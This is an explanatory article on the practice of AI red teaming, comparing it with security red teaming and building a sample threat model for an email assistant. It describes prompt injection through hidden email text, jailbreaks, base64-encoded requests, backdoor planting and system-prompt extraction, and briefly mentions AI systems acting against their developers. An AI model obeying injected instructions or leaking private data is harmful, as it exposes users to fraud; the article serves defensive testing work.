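# Efforts to Restore Security Rigor to AI Red Teaming

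## Red teaming in security and in AI

A red team is a group that imitates an adversary to find out how a system or organisation would fail under real attack. The team works for the organisation it attacks and reports its findings so that the defenders (the "blue team") can improve. Armies used the method first, and computer security specialists adopted it in the 1980s. Since about 2022, companies that build generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code on request, have also called much of their own testing "red teaming". This testing has mostly consisted of typing requests into a model until the model produces something harmful.

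*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red teaming to *Kriegsspiel*, a table-top game adopted by the Prussian army in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government with a red side for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computing in the 1980s by having independent evaluators attack classified systems as an enemy might. Private "tiger teams" did similar work for companies in the 1990s. After the attacks of September 2001, the exercises expanded beyond computers, and testers also tried to walk into buildings and deceive staff.

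The military also used red teams to challenge the assumptions in its own side's plans, and the US Army set up a school at Fort Leavenworth to teach officers how to do this. Majumdar and colleagues consider this critical exercise the original purpose of red teaming, and they regard even the computer security version, which focuses on breaking in, as a narrowing of it.

### Testing a bank's network

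Suppose a bank wants to know how safe its payment system is. The cheapest step is a vulnerability scan, in which a program compares what it finds on the bank's machines, such as an outdated web server, with a list of known flaws. The scan produces a list of possible weaknesses that nobody has yet tried to exploit. In a penetration test, people have an agreed amount of time to find and exploit weaknesses in a named system, such as the online banking site. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), a US government handbook, classifies scanning as a technique for identifying weaknesses and penetration testing as a technique for validating them.

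A red team exercise imitates a specific attacker. For example, if a criminal group has been robbing banks by mailing forged invoices to clerks and working its way from a clerk's computer to the payment system, the red team uses the same methods on a bank's live systems. The security staff on duty do not know that it is a test. The bank learns which flaws let the testers through, whether anyone noticed, and what they did about it. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a scheme for such exercises, distinguishes them from penetration tests, which assess technical weaknesses in detail, often in a single system, but leave out the full course of a targeted attack on an institution's people, processes and technology.

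Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required large banks that supervisors identify as systemically important to undergo a red teaming exercise at least every three years, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025). The act's term for this is "threat-led penetration testing", so terminology is not fully consistent in security either.

Before the exercise begins, the bank needs a threat model, a written statement of what it is protecting, what harm it wants to prevent, who might attack, and what access and resources the attacker would have. For example, the bank might want to protect its payment system from fraudulent transfers by a criminal gang that has months to work but no insider. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *threat modeling* more abstractly as a risk assessment that models both the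 attack and the defence. Adversary emulation is testing with the methods that a particular attacker, or type of attacker, is known or expected to use.

Security specialists describe those methods as tactics, techniques and procedures, or TTPs. NIST's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures* entry arranges them by increasing detail. For the gang, one tactic is to gain a first foothold in the bank, the technique is a deceptive email, and the procedure is the exact sequence of steps, including which forged invoice to send, from which address, and which program it should be opened in. This detail matters when judging a test, because two teams that both report that they "tried phishing" may have done very different things.

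The bank and the testers also agree rules of engagement, which cover scope, permitted methods, limits, legal protection and reporting. NIST (2008) describes them as detailed guidelines and constraints that the parties set before a security test starts. These rules matter because, as the ECB warns, a test can crash live systems or expose data, and ruses against employees need legal analysis first.

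### Attacks made of words

A large language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in reply. Its developer trains it to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets the model to produce what that training was meant to prevent.

Prompt injection is a different problem, in which an application's model obeys instructions that go against the operator's intent, and the user may be the victim. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account by Microsoft's AI Red Team, describes a scammer who emails someone whose assistant summarises messages. Hidden text in the email instructs the assistant to show a malicious link. The attack works because language models often fail to distinguish the operator's instructions from the material they are processing. Injection through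 an email or web page that the model reads is called indirect.

The risks are greater when the system is an agent, which takes actions through tools as well as producing text. An agent with access to files and an email account can leak those files by email.

A model-level test examines only the model's responses, while a system-level test examines the deployed application, including its data sources, tools, permissions, filters and ordinary software. Microsoft illustrated the difference in August 2023 with its own products. Its testers had examined the language model GPT-4 by itself, and then the whole of Bing Chat, the search service built on it. Tests of the model alone can show early on how people might misuse it, but failures that arise from the connections between model and software appear only in the application.

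### The DEF CON contest of 2023

When ChatGPT made a language model available to the general public in November 2022, people immediately began trying to make it misbehave. Nine months later, 2,244 people tried to do the same to models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in the Generative Red Team Challenge at DEF CON, a large hacker conference in Las Vegas. Each participant had 50 minutes to complete as many of 21 challenges as possible, according to the organisers' Business Wire release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The White House supported the event. A report carried by Michigan Public (2023) observed that the competitors used words where a hacker would normally use code or hardware.

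The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, give the wording of all 21 tasks. In 20 of them the player had to "get the model to" do something, and in the other to "convince" it. The goal was usually a statement, such as a wrong sum, an invented mountain range or a US law that does not exist. Two tasks were closer to a break-in. In one, the player had to obtain a hidden credit card number, and in the other, the player took the role of an employee who talks an AI administrator into granting administrator rights. These two tasks accounted for 3,728 of the 17,469 conversations, about 21%. But the card number was fake and the company was fictional, so success still produced only text. Two other tasks asked for a harmful reply by "prompt injection", which in stricter usage would be a jailbreak.

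The source of the tasks matters as much as their form. The bank's red team bases its scenarios on the behaviour of criminals. The contest's designers based their tasks on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House document on protecting the public from automated systems, and matched each task to principles such as privacy or freedom from algorithmic discrimination. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a product treats people badly, but it doesn't identify who would attack the product, with what access, and for what gain.

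*Generative Red Team Recap*, by AI Village, which hosted the contest, gives recruitment as a main motive. The organisers had not set out to replace security testing. Machine learning security requires knowledge of two difficult fields, and an earlier contest in evading malware detectors had attracted skilled entrants but not a broad public. Prompting a model did not require that knowledge. After ChatGPT's release, the model developers were defensive about public criticism, and by the end of January 2023 the organisers had decided to cancel the event. A trial with students that March and interest from the White House brought the companies back.

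One result of the contest supports a broader idea of red teaming. The organisers' later report, summarised in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), found that the most successful strategies were hard to tell from ordinary prompting. A player who spoke with authority on a subject could get a model to agree with something false, and a sincere but mistaken user might do the same by accident. Testers can find such failures without imitating a criminal. The comparison between models is weaker evidence, because some companies supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied models with added safety layers, which were closer to whole systems.

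### Definitions built on outputs

Official descriptions of AI red teaming followed the contest's pattern. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, written for the White House, Mislove (2023) said participants had tried to make the models "produce undesirable outputs or otherwise fail". Two months later, President Biden's executive order on AI defined AI red teaming as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities. It mentioned adversarial methods, but its first examples of flaws were harmful or discriminatory outputs. *AI Red-Teaming is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a policy brief by Friedler, Singh and colleagues, likewise defined the method by its results, as people interacting with a system to try to make it produce "undesired outcomes".

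NIST's *red team* entry, taken from a 2022 glossary for US national security systems, describes a team that emulates a potential adversary's attack on an organisation's security. The team aims to improve the defence by demonstrating the impact of successful attacks and what works for the defenders. The newer definitions keep the search for failure but omit the particular adversary and the defenders, whose response the bank's exercise was partly meant to test.

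Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) noticed the change straight after the 2023 contest. They called the new practice prompt hacking and reported that some experts thought it resembled stress testing of software more than cyber red teaming. They also pointed out that a definition built on prompts excludes every AI system that does not take instructions in ordinary language. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) found that the term had widely become shorthand for "prompt-based adversarial testing", although most conference-goers with a security background still understood it as breaking into networks. The analysts held that neither kind of test can replace the other, since they assess different things.

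The disagreement extends beyond terminology to whether AI red teaming requires an adversary. After a December 2024 workshop with participants from government, universities and industry, CSET (2025) reported general agreement that AI red teaming involves adversarial methods. Some practitioners dissented, holding that it now covers so much safety testing that it need not involve an adversary. CSET added that most exercises still examined single models in isolation, and academic critics who surveyed the practice made a similar complaint. The broad usage persists in TDWI's *AI Red-Teaming* (2026), an introduction for people who work with data, where the simulated adversary is anyone who might try to make an AI system behave badly.

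### Security work before ChatGPT

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, which does not fit the account that AI companies borrowed a rigorous practice and removed its rigor. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the team worked at first on traditional security flaws and on evasion attacks against classical machine learning systems, which sort or score things rather than generate them. An attacker evades a malware detector, for example, by altering a malicious file until the detector classifies it as harmless. The team's founder, writing in SC Media, traced AI red teaming to the researchers who studied such attacks, long a "neglected middle child of computer science".

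In 2019 Nick Landers and Will Pearce obtained what was, by AI Village's account, the first CVE (an entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities) for a machine learning system. In October 2020 Microsoft, the non-profit research organisation MITRE and several partners released the Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Matrix, a framework to help security analysts detect and respond to attacks on such systems. During this period, people at AI Village often complained that the threat models in academic papers on AI security did not apply to the real world.

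At Microsoft, the term "red teaming" broadened after 2022, and the company wrote in 2023 of a "more expanded meaning". In 2021 the team's operations dealt primarily with application security. As Microsoft added language models to its products, beginning with Bing Chat in February 2023, a growing share of the work went into harmful content, and the testers began to imitate ordinary users as well as attackers. They still tested for data theft, leaked credentials and remote code execution, and the method the team later published still includes the actor and the tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). At DEF CON, by contrast, the public saw little besides prompting.

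Google and NVIDIA also kept security attacks in their programmes. CSET found that Google's red team tried to copy models outright and to plant backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave as the attacker chooses. It found that NVIDIA's team examined the whole development process. Both companies have large security staffs. CSET cautioned that many AI developers lack comparable staff, so organisations are likely to mean different things by red teaming.

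## What critics say AI red teaming lost

When organisations mean different things by red teaming, outsiders can judge an exercise only if its organisers say what they tested, how, and against whom. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) looked for this information and found much of it missing. The Carnegie Mellon University researchers wanted to know whether red teaming was defined well enough for a regulator to require it. They started from President Biden's executive order, which mentions red teaming eight times but leaves open which risks it can catch, who should take part and what should happen to the findings.

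### Six exercises and 104 papers

Feffer and colleagues collected public reports and news stories about six exercises. Microsoft tested Bing Chat, OpenAI tested GPT-4, DeepMind tested its language model Gopher, and Anthropic tested two versions of Claude. The sixth exercise was the DEF CON contest.

In one exercise Anthropic looked specifically for national security risks. More often, organisers asked for "harmful" behaviour of any kind, hoping that varied testers would find varied problems. But testers short of time kept returning to whatever worked. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research institute Data & Society and the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, gives an example from Anthropic's paid crowdworkers. Some wrote one template, asking for an insulting term, starting with a given letter, for a given group,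 and then swapped in new letters and groups.

Testers differed in their resources as well as their goals. Crowdworkers and contest players spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task and could use only the model's ordinary interface. Experts had more time, and in two cases testing before release lasted six or seven months. Some also got versions of the model without its safeguards. In other exercises, language models wrote the attacks.

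Organisers published examples of the harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases, and none published the full cost. Every exercise found problems, including some that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, yet no organiser withheld a model because of the findings. The tests may still have been useful, since a company can repair a flaw before release, but the companies often described their repairs too vaguely for an outsider to tell whether they had worked. Feffer and colleagues also see a problem with incentives, because an internal team may never recommend blocking its employer's product and an external team usually lacks the power to block it.

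Feffer and colleagues then sorted 104 research papers by the kind of risk each covered. They call a risk "dissentive" if people may disagree about its definition or seriousness, as with hate speech, and "consentive" if people agree that it is unacceptable anywhere, as with a leak of private data. Of the papers, 69 covered dissentive risks, 19 covered consentive risks, 14 covered both and 2 covered neither. The researchers think this balance is wrong, partly because efforts to suppress disputed content have made some models refuse harmless questions, such as how to buy a can of Coke.

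The papers' assumptions about the attacker also varied. Some researchers assumed a person who can only type prompts. Others assumed someone who can tamper with the training data, or who has enough computing power to search automatically for strings of characters that defeat the model's safeguards. Part of this variety comes from how Feffer and colleagues searched for papers. They looked for "jailbreak" as well as "red-teaming" because the techniques are similar, so their total may include work by researchers who never called it red teaming.

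"Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" concludes that offering red teaming as the answer to every worry about AI verges on "security theater", a show of protection that provides little of it. The paper limits this criticism to red teaming as publicly described and allows that companies may be testing effectively in private.

As a remedy, Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions for the people who run a test. The main ones are these:

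| When | Questions |
|---|---|
| Before | Which version of the system is under test, and with which safeguards? What is the threat model? Which weakness is the team looking for, why that one, and how much risk is acceptable? What would count as success, and could someone else repeat the test? Who is on the team, and what might they overlook? |
| During | How much time and computing power do the testers have, and does this match a real adversary's? What access, instructions and tools do they get? |
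| After | Who sees the report, and what do the organisers hold back, and why? What did the test cost? Did it meet the criteria set beforehand? Who will make the repairs, and how will anyone check that they work? |

The question about a real adversary's resources is awkward for a contest like DEF CON's, because a criminal gang may have months to attack a system, far longer than contestants get. The list is still a proposal, and Feffer and colleagues leave evaluating it to future work.

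### Stages missing from the literature

A security engagement begins with pre-engagement, when the client and the testers agree on the threat model and the rules. The later stages are scanning, vulnerability analysis (working out which weaknesses an attacker could use) and exploitation. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which the US Department of Defense funds, reviewed 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming for a 2025 technical report, *What Can GenAI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?* They noted which stages each paper covered. Later that year, *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, by Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, used these counts to argue that the two fields should merge.

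All 99 AI papers reported an attack on an AI component, but none reported a pre-engagement stage, scanning, vulnerability analysis or the exploitation of ordinary software. The 69 cyber papers covered the stages of an engagement better, though without reporting any attacks on AI components.

Some of this contrast probably comes from how the papers were sorted. A paper about breaking into a network would hardly count as AI red teaming, and much security writing predates the spread of AI products. The missing early stages are more informative, because people testing a model can still write down a scope and an adversary first.

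Even so, a literature review measures only what people publish. Academic researchers publish an attack because it is new, and they often have no client to agree on a scope with. Company testers do have clients, but their agreements and test plans usually stay confidential. So if a review finds no examples of a practice, it may be that nobody did the work or that nobody wrote it up. In one known exception to the pattern, Microsoft's AI Red Team reported finding a server-side request forgery in an AI application that processes video. This familiar software flaw lets an attacker make a server send requests on the attacker's behalf, and a prompt-only test would not look for it.

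Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and participants in public events. One practitioner said that much AI red teaming consisted of routine checks that developers should have completed before release, whereas red teams are "for the stuff you haven't considered". But another, who works on the security of generative AI, described asking questions about the system around a model: who had built the model, how it reached its users, what it would connect to, and whether an intruder could replace it on the public site that hosted it.

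Singh and colleagues noticed that people who worry about deliberate attackers pay more attention to whole-system methods, such as simulations, than people who look for harm to ordinary users. In one RAND study, testers played malicious actors planning a biological attack, and the researchers compared plans made with and without a language model. That exercise had an adversary, a goal and a baseline. Twenty-six interviews cannot show how common such work is, but they make it unlikely that AI red teaming as a whole has no threat models. The loss seems concentrated in testing for harmful content.

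The three main critiques should not count as independent evidence either, because Sinha, Feffer and their colleague Hoda Heidari worked on the 2024 survey, the review of 168 papers and the argument for a merger.

### The argument for merging the two fields

Sinha and colleagues call AI red teaming a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red teaming. They base this on three claims, one each about attackers, products and institutions.

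Critics argue that attackers take the easiest way in, whether it runs through a model or a badly configured server. A red team is defined by its imitation of attackers, and a team that tests only the AI or only the software fails to imitate them. Sinha and colleagues apply the same reasoning to work on jailbreaks, where researchers often compete for small gains in success rate without asking whether an attacker could have found the same material with a web search. The argument is convincing for attackers who want money or data, but weaker when the harm lies in the reply itself. When a medical chatbot gives a patient bad advice, for example, there may be no attacker to imitate.

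Critics argue that most AI systems, such as chatbots, self-driving cars and agents, consist of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software, so a serious flaw is more likely to come from how the parts depend on each other than from the model alone. Parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together, and sound controls can make a secure system out of an insecure model. This argument fits finished products well, but it fits less well when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download. An attacker can then run the model without the developer's filters, and, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, the developer can't repair the copies.

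Security has had decades to develop rules of engagement, structured threat modelling, procedures for reporting flaws, and shared collections of tools such as Kali Linux and Metasploit. Sinha and colleagues expect extending these to AI to be faster and cheaper than building replacements. As an example of poor coordination, they cite researchers who found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which fixed the problem. Google later released models with the same weakness. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (2024) makes a similar argument in *AI Red Teaming: Applying Software TEVV for AI Evaluations*. It urges AI evaluators to build on TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation), which software specialists have practised for more than four decades, rather than reinvent it.

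The claims about attackers and products justify joint tests, but they don't show that the two professions should share institutions, because a client could hire specialists from both for one engagement and leave everything else separate. The case for merging the professions depends on how well security's institutions suit AI. Sinha and colleagues work at an institute that publishes a standard guide to disclosing software flaws, so they are proposing to extend a system their employer helped build.

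The merger would not bring guarantees either, which security testing never offered. Singh and colleagues quote a 1972 study in which James Anderson concluded that if a "tiger team" fails to break into a computer system, the system's security is unknown. One of their interviewees made the same point about AI by comparing red teaming to a rapid COVID-19 test, where a positive result means a good deal but a negative one means very little.

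### Whether AI is different in kind

Opponents of a merger argue that AI is fundamentally different from ordinary software. Sinha and colleagues report that some of them want separate centres to coordinate reports of AI flaws and separate reward schemes for the people who find them. Others fear that security procedures would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Peterson (2025), in *AI Red Teaming: Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security*, says that security red teams examine networks, software and infrastructure, while AI red teams examine a model's behaviour, decisions and outputs. The article's publisher, TrojAI, sells AI security products, so it has a commercial reason to present AI testing as a separate service.

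Practitioners whom Singh and colleagues interviewed offer better support. They pointed out that a generative model accepts an almost unlimited range of inputs, that its developers don't fully know what is in its training data, and that customers use it in ways the developers never foresaw. One also cited the weakness that makes prompt injection possible. Repair also differs. Programmers can often fix an ordinary flaw with a small change to the code, but researchers have spent more than a decade on adversarial examples, slight changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it, and have made little progress in preventing them.

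Sinha and colleagues accept most of these differences but argue that even if the systems are fundamentally different, their vulnerabilities are of the same kind, because an attacker treats them all as ways in. This is a good reason to test the model and the software together, but it does not settle whether the same rules for reporting and repair will suit both.

The critics' better argument on that question is precedent. Security specialists already deal with flaws that nobody can fully fix, such as Spectre (a class of weaknesses in modern processors) and the insecure protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks. In both cases, engineers block the known attacks and add layers of defence around the weakness. Security teams also extended their work to the internet, cloud computing and connected household devices, each of which once seemed new.

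These precedents have limits. Engineers can explain how Spectre works, but they often can't say why a language model failed on one input and not on another. Sinha and colleagues list this opacity among the properties that set AI apart, and they ask security teams to learn new techniques for it, such as randomised testing and searches for rare failures. They also want more time for disclosure when a flaw has no fix. After these concessions, the remaining dispute is whether existing institutions can change enough, which will depend on how they handle actual cases.

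### Harm without an attacker

Other critics think a return to security would recover only part of what red teaming was. Majumdar and colleagues want AI testers to adopt security's frameworks for describing attackers and its habits of monitoring and incident response, but they object to starting with a finished product. In their scheme, red teaming begins when someone first proposes an AI system. The team asks whether the problem needs AI, why the project's backers want the system, whom it might harm, and what it must never do. The work continues through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance until the organisation retires the system, when old backups may still expose personal information.

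For example, a bank could build a system to decide loan applications and have an excellent red team confirm that no criminal can manipulate it, without anyone having asked whether the bank should decide loans this way.

Singh and colleagues question whose interests the test serves. They quote a security professional who says the job is "to improve the security of the client". The client's interests may diverge from the public's, since a fault can hurt users without hurting the company. They also observe that a system can produce harmful output when nobody is attacking it. In the 2023 Adversarial Nibbler challenge, participants looked for innocent prompts that made image generators produce unsafe pictures, and found that prompts containing the words "full body", "beach" and "ocean" could produce nudity. A threat model that lists only attackers would omit such failures. One company practitioner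 disliked calling such tests red teaming because the term "does cast our users as the adversary".

Security specialists can answer that clients are free to add these harms to the scope. Sinha and colleagues advise teams to consult psychologists, sociologists or virologists if the goals of the engagement include social harms. But the client still decides whether to include them, and Singh and colleagues do not want to rely on the client's judgement. They would involve the public while developers are still shaping a system, and they regard contests that only invite people to prompt a finished model as a narrow form of participation.

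Red teaming takes a lot of skilled labour, so security teams concentrate on the most likely and most damaging attacks. Under the wider conception, a team must also examine the product's purpose, its data and its effects on society, and may examine none of them in depth. Majumdar and colleagues partly address this problem by dividing the work among lawyers, managers, ethicists and engineers, but they have not shown the full scheme working in an organisation. Singh and colleagues think that people who test for social harms would benefit from using more of security's methods, and from safety engineering, which studies how unsafe routines come to seem normal.

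### Disputes about facts and disputes about purpose

Better records could settle some of these disagreements. Contracts and test plans would show how often AI teams skip the preparatory stages. Incident reports would show whether attackers usually enter AI products through the model or through the software around it. Whether security's methods transfer to AI is also an empirical question. Majumdar and colleagues recommend those methods but concede that they may not transfer, because AI behaves probabilistically. Researchers could give a mixed team and two separate teams the same product and the same total time, then compare the serious flaws they find. Sinha and colleagues make no such comparison.

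Whether a red team should answer to the company or to the public, and whether it may recommend abandoning the product, are questions about the purpose of the exercise. They can't be settled by experiment, and the choice of method depends on the answers. CSET's *AI Red Teaming Design* illustrates this dependence with a red team at a bank, where lockpicks help a tester who is checking the doors but may give away one who is trying to talk past the staff.

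Who should do the testing depends largely on its purpose. An expert on AI governance complained to Singh and colleagues that developers recruit people "off the street" with no training in how to test. An expert on auditing algorithms argued that specialists are the less representative testers, since anyone can use these systems. Each is right about a different exercise, because it takes skill to imitate a skilled intruder, but ordinary people are needed to find out what goes wrong when people like them use a system.

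Even when the testers are ordinary people, red teaming can't show how often a harm occurs. Another auditing expert told Singh and colleagues that testers try as many things as they can instead of going about their daily tasks. If nobody uses an image generator to make pictures of nurses, it matters less that it draws every nurse as a white woman. Researchers have to study a product after its release to learn how often users encounter a failure.

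## Writing the threat model and the rules of engagement

Before anyone attacks an AI product, the client and the testers have to decide which failures they are looking for and what the testers may do to find them. In a January 2025 paper on the lessons of testing 100 products, Microsoft's AI Red Team explained how it decides which failures to look for. The team carried out more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products between 2021 and October 2024, Bullwinkel and colleagues write. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% of the products were applications and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins (add-ons to a larger product), and 15% were copilots, Microsoft's name for its AI assistants. So about three-quarters of the products were systems built around a model.

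The team describes every operation, whatever the product, with the same five terms:

- **System:** the model or application under test, from end to end.
- **Actor:** the person or people whom the testers imitate.
- **TTPs:** the tactics, techniques and procedures that the testers use. Where possible, the team takes the names of tactics and techniques from two public catalogues, MITRE ATT&CK for attacks on ordinary computer systems and MITRE ATLAS for attacks on AI.
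- **Weakness:** the flaw in the system that makes the attack possible.
- **Impact:** the damage that follows, such as stolen data or harmful content.

In Microsoft's example of the scammer's email, the System is the mail assistant, the Actor is the scammer, and the technique is indirect prompt injection. The Weakness is the model's failure to separate instructions from other text. The Impact depends on where the malicious link leads, and might be data theft or malware installation. A single operation can involve several techniques, weaknesses and impacts. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the remedies.

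### Starting from the harm

Impact comes last in the scheme, but Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with it. The team first considers what real-world damage the product could do, then works backwards to the ways an adversary could cause it.

A tester who instead starts with a technique, such as a newly published jailbreak, will learn whether it works on this product, but its success may not matter if the product holds no secrets and can take no actions. The tester is also unlikely to notice flaws in the software around the model. A tester who starts from the theft of a customer file has to consider every way of stealing it, including weak passwords as well as deceptive prompts.

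Microsoft presents this as a lesson from experience. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not compare operations that started from harms with those that started from techniques, so the method is supported by their reasoning and the team's long practice.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes free guidance on software security, recommends a similar order. *AI security testing*, from the OWASP AI Exchange, has testers define their objectives and scope, then study the system, then identify threats and the people behind them, and only then design attacks. When it announced its guide to red teaming generative AI, OWASP (2025) advised readers to choose threats by use case, for example prompt injection for a public chatbot and data leakage for a company with sensitive intellectual property. The advice is sound, but prompt injection is a method, while data leakage is a harm. The operator of a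 public chatbot still has to work out what an attacker would gain by injecting instructions into it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues predict a system's harms by looking at what it can do and where people will use it. Some attacks work only on capable models. For example, a large model may decode and follow a request written in base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. A small model may be unable to decode it, so testing that model with encoded attacks would probably waste time. A small model may also have too little knowledge of biological or chemical weapons to need a test for that risk. When the team tested Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following users' instructions, which may also make a model easier to jailbreak.

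An exclusion based on a model's limits can go out of date quickly. A company may replace the model behind a product without changing anything users see, and the new model may read base64 easily. The threat model should therefore list the model's version next to any such exclusion, so that someone reconsiders the exclusion when the version changes.

How much a failure matters depends on where the model is used. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare the same language model as a creative writing assistant and as a tool that summarises patients' medical records. The second use is clearly more dangerous, although the model's abilities are identical. Microsoft also distinguishes risks to business customers from risks to consumers, and recommends a separate approach for specialised users such as those in healthcare.

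### The ordinary user as Actor

The Actor in Microsoft's scheme may be hostile or harmless. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish a user who deliberately bypasses the safeguards to get harmful content from one who gets it by accident. They think the accidental case is probably worse, and they criticise most AI safety research for assuming hostile intent. The Actor has no bad intentions in two of their five published cases, which involve a distressed person talking to a chatbot and an average user of an image generator.

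A team can record a chatbot's bad advice to a grieving user in the same form as a data theft, and the same managers can compare the two. This partly answers critics who say that threat models leave out harm that involves no attacker.

But the scheme's vocabulary comes from attacks and does not always fit. Microsoft's record of the distressed-user case lists "Defense Evasion" as a tactic, a term for an attacker's efforts to get past safeguards. A grieving user isn't trying to get past safeguards and has no goal, budget or set of known methods for the testers to emulate.

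The results also mean different things for attackers and ordinary users. An attacker can keep trying, so a single success may be enough to show a serious problem. For ordinary users, the company needs to know how often the failure happens, which red teaming can't measure. It makes sense to test for both, but to write separate threat models and report the results separately. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether a skilled attacker needed three weeks to get a harmful reply or a customer got it with one question.

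Microsoft's definition also limits the Actor to people. Sinha and colleagues point out that an AI system that acts against its developers' intentions is itself the adversary, and they suggest a parallel with security's work on insiders who betray their employer. In 2025 they judged that such systems posed very little risk so far or had misbehaved only in artificial scenarios. The incidents of 2026, described below, have made this possibility harder to leave out of a threat model for an agent.

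### A threat model for a mail assistant

A hypothetical company sells machine parts and receives orders, questions and payment queries at one published email address. Its assistant reads every incoming message, summarises it for the staff, and searches older mail for background. The assistant can also send replies without anyone's approval. An outside provider runs the language model, and the company runs everything else, including the mail server, the search and sending tools, a filter for suspicious incoming mail, and a log of what the assistant does. All the company's numbers are also invented.

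The managers are most worried about payment fraud, in which a criminal writes to a customer in the company's name and asks for the next payment to go to a new bank account. The request is much more convincing if it gives the right invoice number, amount and due date, and all three are in the inbox. The criminal might get them by sending a message that makes the assistant forward old mail to the wrong address. The criminal might also get them without going through the model, by guessing a clerk's password, finding a copy of the mailbox on a badly protected server, or telephoning a clerk and asking.

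Working backwards from the fraud in this way, the company and its testers might agree on the following threat model:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Asset | The details of about 300 unpaid invoices in the shared inbox |
| Attacker | A fraudster outside the company who wants money and does not care which customer loses it |
| Access | Can write to the published address, read any reply, and reach the company's public web pages, including the staff login page. Has no account, and cannot see the assistant's instructions or the inside of the model |
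| Resources | One moderately skilled person with three weeks, $2,000, ordinary email accounts and publicly available AI tools |
| Harm | The fraudster learns the number, amount and due date of at least one unpaid invoice |
| Exclusions | Dishonest staff, break-ins at the model's provider, entry to the building, telephone calls to staff, attempts to overload the inbox, and rude or false replies that disclose no invoice |

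The harm entry lists disclosure of an invoice, the step before the fraud, because the testers can't cheat real customers. They can observe a disclosure, and two people looking at the same outgoing message should agree on whether it happened.

The access entry rules out some methods. Researchers often attack models with gradient-based methods, which use calculations inside the model to find an input that produces the reply they want. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that these methods usually require full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't give. The fraudster has no such access, so the testers shouldn't use these methods.

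Sinha and colleagues recommend defining the attacker and the resources from threat intelligence (information about what real attackers have been doing) and the system's own records. In this example, the company might have received 40 forged payment requests last year, all by ordinary email and none showing unusual skill. The company should also check the entry against what an attacker could gain. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the aim of practical security as making an attack cost more than it is worth, since no system can withstand an attacker with unlimited resources. If one successful message could expose all 300 invoices, a patient criminal might spend far more than $2,000, and the company would have reason to pay for a second test with a larger budget.

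Each exclusion needs a reason too. Dishonest staff are out of scope because they can already read the inbox, so the assistant adds little to that danger. The company cannot authorize a break-in at its provider. Telephone calls would test the clerks more than the assistant, and deceiving employees raises legal questions. The login page and the servers stay in scope because a fraudster would use whichever path was easiest.

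Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a language model given untrusted input can produce any output, and that a model given private information will reveal it. The mail assistant receives both, since strangers' messages and customers' invoices arrive in the same inbox. On this assumption, the testers would learn more by checking whether anything stops the outgoing mail after the model has obeyed the fraudster than by proving again that a message can mislead the model.

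The same harm can happen without a fraudster. A clerk might ask the assistant to send an invoice to "Anna" when two customers have that name, and the assistant might choose the wrong one. The company should write this up separately, with the clerk as the Actor and normal work as the conditions, and measure how often it happens.

### "Try to break the assistant"

Suppose the company had hired the same testers and told them only to try to break the assistant. One tester might get it to write an insulting poem about a customer, and another might get it to reveal its operator's instructions. A third, using a staff account that the company had supplied for convenience, might get it to list every unpaid invoice. All three could report success, but the fraudster has no use for a poem and doesn't have a staff account. The tests would not have shown whether a stranger could extract an invoice by sending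 an email.

The testers would also not know when they had finished. They would probably stop when time ran out or when they had enough examples to fill a report. If they found nothing, the managers would learn only that some unspecified attempts had failed. With the threat model, failing to obtain an invoice still doesn't prove that the system is secure, but the managers learn that a team with this access, three weeks and $2,000 did not succeed. They can then decide whether they are worried about stronger attackers.

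Open-ended testing is still useful because a threat model written in advance can contain only dangers that someone has already imagined. Sinha and colleagues accept speculative threat models as a way to discover new attacks if the models are comprehensive and grounded in reality. The parts company could set aside two of its 15 testing days for testers to explore whatever made them curious, and report the results under a separate heading. Any danger they found that the managers had overlooked could go into the next threat model.

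### Dividing the duties

The rules of engagement limit what the testers may do and state each side's duties to the other. Sinha and colleagues divide these duties between the red team and the host, the organisation whose system is being tested.

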